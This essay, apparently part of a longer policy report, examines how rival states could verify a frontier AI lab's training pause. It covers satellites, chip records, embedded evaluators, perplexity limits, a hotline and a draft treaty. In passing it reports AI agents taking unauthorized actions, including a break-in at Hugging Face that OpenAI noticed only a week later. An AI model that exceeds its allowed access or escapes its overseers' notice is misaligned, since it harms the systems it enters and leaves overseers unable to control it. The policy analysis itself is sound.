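OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), which gives no start date for the pause. The company used the time to secure its training environments. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, as were many jobs involving an upcoming model called Astra. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

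Anthropic followed with its own account on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had stopped using its riskier training environments on unreleased models for several weeks, and had also suspended tests of the models' hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* pointed out that most of the training had resumed by the time the public heard about the pause. Anthropic also described an earlier freeze, in April, when it allowed no changes to its training environments for about a month while engineers repaired them.

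Outsiders got one early sign on August 7, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra and would slow the model's development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By OpenAI's definition, a model with critical ability can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The announcement resembled the opening premise of the exposure argument, that a lab reveals a dangerous capability is near when it slows down.

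No foreign state is publicly known to have made a hostile response, but that is weak evidence that pauses are safe. Sabotage might have stayed secret. A rival that first learned of Anthropic's pause on August 31 had little time left to exploit it, and neither company had stopped trying to build stronger models. The pauses were also brief. As an invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that pauses are harmless and a 50 percent chance that each month of a pause carries a 5 percent risk of attack. Six weeks without an attack should lower the analyst's estimate that pauses are dangerous only from 50 to 48 percent.

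OpenAI's behavior in September was even harder to read from outside. It released GPT-6 Astra early that month, so anyone judging the company by its products would have thought it was speeding up. In late November, its leaders wrote that they had also paused training and testing of their most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

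Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

### Four kinds of pause compared

How much a rival could verify depends on what the lab stops. The restart times below are rough judgments, because no frontier lab has yet resumed work after a long halt.

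| Design | What remains in the lab | Time to resume | What an outsider could check | What checking reveals to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold release but use stronger models internally | Everything, with the strongest model at work | None needed | Only that no new product has appeared | Very little, unless testers report what the hidden model can do |
| Stop large training runs | Weights, chips, staff and continuing research | Days | Whether big clusters are training, given access to chip records | Which sites matter most and when they restart |
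| Stop AI-run research | Weights, chips, staff and human research | Hours | What the lab's AI agents are doing, given access to internal logs | Research methods and how advanced they are |
| Halt all capability work under inspection | Stored weights, idle chips and staff | Days, or months if inspectors remove the chips | Whether chips are off or sealed, and what staff are working on | Where the chips are, how the sites work and who the key people are |

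Some of the most effective ways to pause are the hardest for rivals to see. A lab whose AI agents write most of its code might lose more time by switching them off than by canceling a training run. But it could give the agents' chips to paying customers the same day, and the data center would look no different.

### Satellites and electricity

A frontier data center is hard to hide. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement to stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding the world's AI chips by combining sales records, electricity data, espionage, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a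 Treaty, with Annotations*, would also bar states from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote sensors, as arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did.

These methods can show from a distance that a data center exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not what the chips are computing. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 megawatts, including 400 for training. If it stops training and rents the spare chips to customers, it still uses 1,000. If it leaves them idle, consumption falls to 600, and a foreign analyst has to guess whether the lab has paused, begun repairs or moved the work elsewhere. Safety work also takes power. OpenAI estimated in August that its new system for monitoring model activity needed about a fifth as much computing as the activity itself.

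A data center that has completely shut down is much easier to interpret than one still running. The draft treaty therefore requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot determine. A lab that paused alone could shut down its main training site in the same way. Rivals could observe the shutdown without being let in, and an attacker would learn little from it, because satellites already show where the building is. The shutdown would not prove that the lab hadn't rented chips somewhere else.

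### Records of what the chips do

Inspectors would need information from inside the data center to distinguish training from ordinary use. The draft treaty suggests cameras, measurements of heat and network traffic, monitoring features built into the chips, and declarations by the operator. Inspectors could then rerun a declared job at their own facility and compare the results. They could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, while those that answer customers' questions can work in much smaller groups.

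Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less clear because much of the work is a model producing answers, as it does for customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses both concerned this kind of training, so a check that detects only pretraining could have missed them.

Scher and colleagues think robust checks would at first require inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, because remote methods are immature. Inspectors would also have to know where all the chips are. Otherwise, Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding some. A single lab can't solve this problem, because even perfect records would not cover a government computer running a copy of its model.

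Chip records are also a clear case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proof and security. To rerun a job, inspectors need the lab's code and data, which a rival would want. A detailed record of which machines matter would also help a saboteur. The draft treaty's commentary recommends narrow methods that reveal only what verification requires, but engineers still have to develop many of them.

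### Progress that needs no extra chips

Even a perfect record of chip use would miss much of a lab's progress, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁴ in two years. That is the most the agreement they propose would allow, so a lab could train such a model without breaking the limit.

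Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the computing required to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors who watched only the chips would have had little warning of this jump.

A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz attributed a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing power. An analyst who judged a lab only by the computing power it used could therefore miss much of its progress.

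This matters most for a pause that stops large training runs but lets research continue. Suppose the lab pauses for a year and its methods become three times as efficient. Its first large run after the pause would achieve as much as a run three times the size would have before it. Inspectors could truthfully report that the lab had kept its promise all year, even though the jump in capability its rival feared had grown. In Powell's model of war, sudden jumps cause bargaining to fail.

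Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. They argue that inspectors could monitor a ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these people, encourage whistleblowers and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. This argument was stronger in 2025, when people did most of the research. Inspectors would now also need to read the logs of a lab's AI agents, which contain some of the lab's most valuable ideas.

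### Evaluators inside the lab

Outside evaluators with employee-like access could see much of what satellite images and chip records don't show. They could ask which models exist, read what the agents are working on and talk to the people who would have to organize a restart. Bringing in such evaluators is the first step in Amodei's three-step plan, and he wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. For an American regulator, they may be the best available way to verify a pause.

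A rival state has more reason for doubt, because the lab chooses the evaluators and decides what they see. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. OpenAI limited their 91-page analysis to July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). The limit was defensible, since much of what led to the break-in happened that week. Anthropic also had a reason to redact the most informative parts of METR's later study of Anthropic's research. But a Chinese official would be reading a report by Americans about an American company, based on material the company had agreed to share.

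Honest evaluators can also be wrong if the lab is wrong. Fortune reported that OpenAI discovered its agents' break-in a week after it happened. A lab that can lose track of its agents for a week might sincerely report that they had all stopped work when some had not.

The value of an evaluator's report depends on how likely the evaluator is to detect a false pause. Suppose a rival thinks a lab's pause is 50 percent likely to be real, and evaluators would confirm a real pause 95 percent of the time. If a cheating lab could get a clean report 60 percent of the time, a clean report should raise the rival's estimate to 61 percent. If a cheating lab could get one only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 90 percent.

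In the invented watcher example, the rival needed 53 percent trust to hold back in the starting case and 70 percent once inspections had made an attack easier. A report from evaluators the lab had chosen would therefore be enough if it contained nothing useful to an attacker, but if it exposed how the site worked, the rival would need the more reliable report to hold back.

Evaluators can earn trust by publishing findings that embarrass the lab, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds. A rival would have more confidence in inspectors it had helped to choose. Under the draft treaty, the inspected country and the country requesting a surprise inspection would both have to approve the team, and the inspected country would have to admit it within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year.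 An American lab would understandably be reluctant to give that much access to people acceptable to Beijing, and a lab acting alone would have no agreement defining what they could see or disclose.

### The perplexity limit

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a limit for which outsiders would need to see much less. On November 22 Pachocki argued that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set shared safety standards. Labs would promise not to pass a common limit until they had made enough progress in understanding and monitoring their models. Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

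They wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improved, and thought the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But as Constantin noted, they did not say what that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

Rivals could use a single number, perplexity, to check whether a lab's pretraining had stopped improving. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure for limits on the pace of development. Mowshowitz also supports publishing it, although labs can't easily compare their scores because they divide text differently and use different data. That matters less for judging a pause, since a rival would mainly need to compare one lab's scores over time.

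Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed in a December 4 reply to Pachocki that the measure is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be. But he objected that it ignores reinforcement learning, and that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) cites an example from his post. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5.

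The measure is also a poor test of whether a lab has paused. The summer pauses affected reinforcement learning, so neither they nor the restarts would have shown up in a record of pretraining loss. A lab's score could stay the same for a year while its models became much more capable.

A lab could also cheat easily, by leaving out its best model or quietly changing the sample of private code on which it scores itself. Embedded evaluators could check for both, and The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post includes them while OpenAI's essays do not. But a foreign government would still have to decide whether to trust the evaluators.

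### The hotline and the White House Accord

Governments have begun to create ways to discuss such events, but not ways to verify them. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a Washington summit in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the meeting brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Amodei welcomed the channel, which he called an incident reporting hotline.

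The channel could matter a great deal in the first few hours of a pause. Suppose an American lab shuts down its main data center after losing control of a model. Chinese analysts notice the shutdown and wonder whether the lab is moving the model to a military base. A message sent before rumors spread would give Beijing a harmless explanation to check against what its satellites and spies can see. China could use the same channel to deny responsibility if the Americans suspected sabotage. Neither side would have to believe the other, and a government planning a secret restart could also send a reassuring message.

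The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may eventually supply some of the missing evidence. Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that labs had agreed under it to develop "standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". According to Amodei, the accord also advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. If every major American lab had such evaluators, it would be easier to compare one lab's pause with what the others were doing. This would help show whether the work had simply moved to a competitor, which no single lab can settle. But a rival would benefit only if it received the results and believed them.

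### An agreement with inspectors and penalties

The MIRI proposal goes much further than any of these steps. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². The ban would have covered some models already public in 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times as many operations as the limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist, and they describe how governments could build up to it in stages.

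Under its enforcement terms, countries would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a violator but could then disrupt the violator's work by other means. The draft treaty explicitly allows sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort against a program that violates it. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate, as long as the attack met the treaty's conditions.

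These terms would make an attack on a violator more legitimate, but they would also give some protection to a program that had stopped, because attacks would have to end once the treaty's inspection agency certified that the forbidden work had ceased. A lab that pauses on its own has no inspector whose findings foreign governments have promised to accept. The treaty's protection would still depend on restraint in a crisis, because a country could act on evidence it considered credible and face a formal review only afterward.

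A quick restart would still be a danger under the agreement because members would keep their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that restarted might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world dismantled its chips and chip factories. They chose to let members keep their chips to preserve useful AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. To guard against a sudden exit, the draft treaty would require a country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

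Timing would also affect how intrusive the checks had to be. Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterward inspectors would have to control how people used that system as well as what they trained. A lab that paused just short of a decisive capability might already have a model that could do most AI research. Ensuring that the lab didn't use that model to develop a successor would require much closer supervision than counting large training runs.

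### Which pauses would leave a threshold lab

Withholding a release would be the least reassuring kind of pause to a rival that understood it, because the lab would still be using its strongest model to build the next one. Calling the lab a threshold lab would therefore understate the danger. The rival would also lose a public product it could have studied.

A lab that stopped only its large training runs would look much more like a threshold state, such as Iran after 2003, which had stopped designing weapons but was improving its ability to make the fuel for them. The lab's algorithms would keep getting better, and its idle chips would be ready for the next run. Stopping AI-run research as well would slow the program more, but a rival would have little reason to believe the lab had done so unless someone the rival trusted could see the lab's internal logs.

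An inspected halt of all capability work offers the best chance of lowering a rival's fear, provided the inspectors don't make an attack much easier. It would still leave the lab near the threshold, as Iran was while it kept to the 2015 agreement. Making the halt slower to reverse would move the lab further away. Suppose a lab needs three months of training to finish its system, and a rival takes one month to notice a restart. If the chips are still on site, the rival has two months to respond. If inspectors have put them in storage and it takes six months to bring them back, the rival has eight. It would then have time to investigate an alarming report before acting on it.

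A company that paused alone would probably refuse to give up its chips, especially if Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company could catch up with a paused United States in about six months. But it could turn off its largest training site, stop the agents that work on new models, and let evaluators publish what they found. Washington could use the new channel to tell Beijing before the shutdown began. The lab could still restart within days, but Chinese officials would have more evidence than they had in the summer of 2026.
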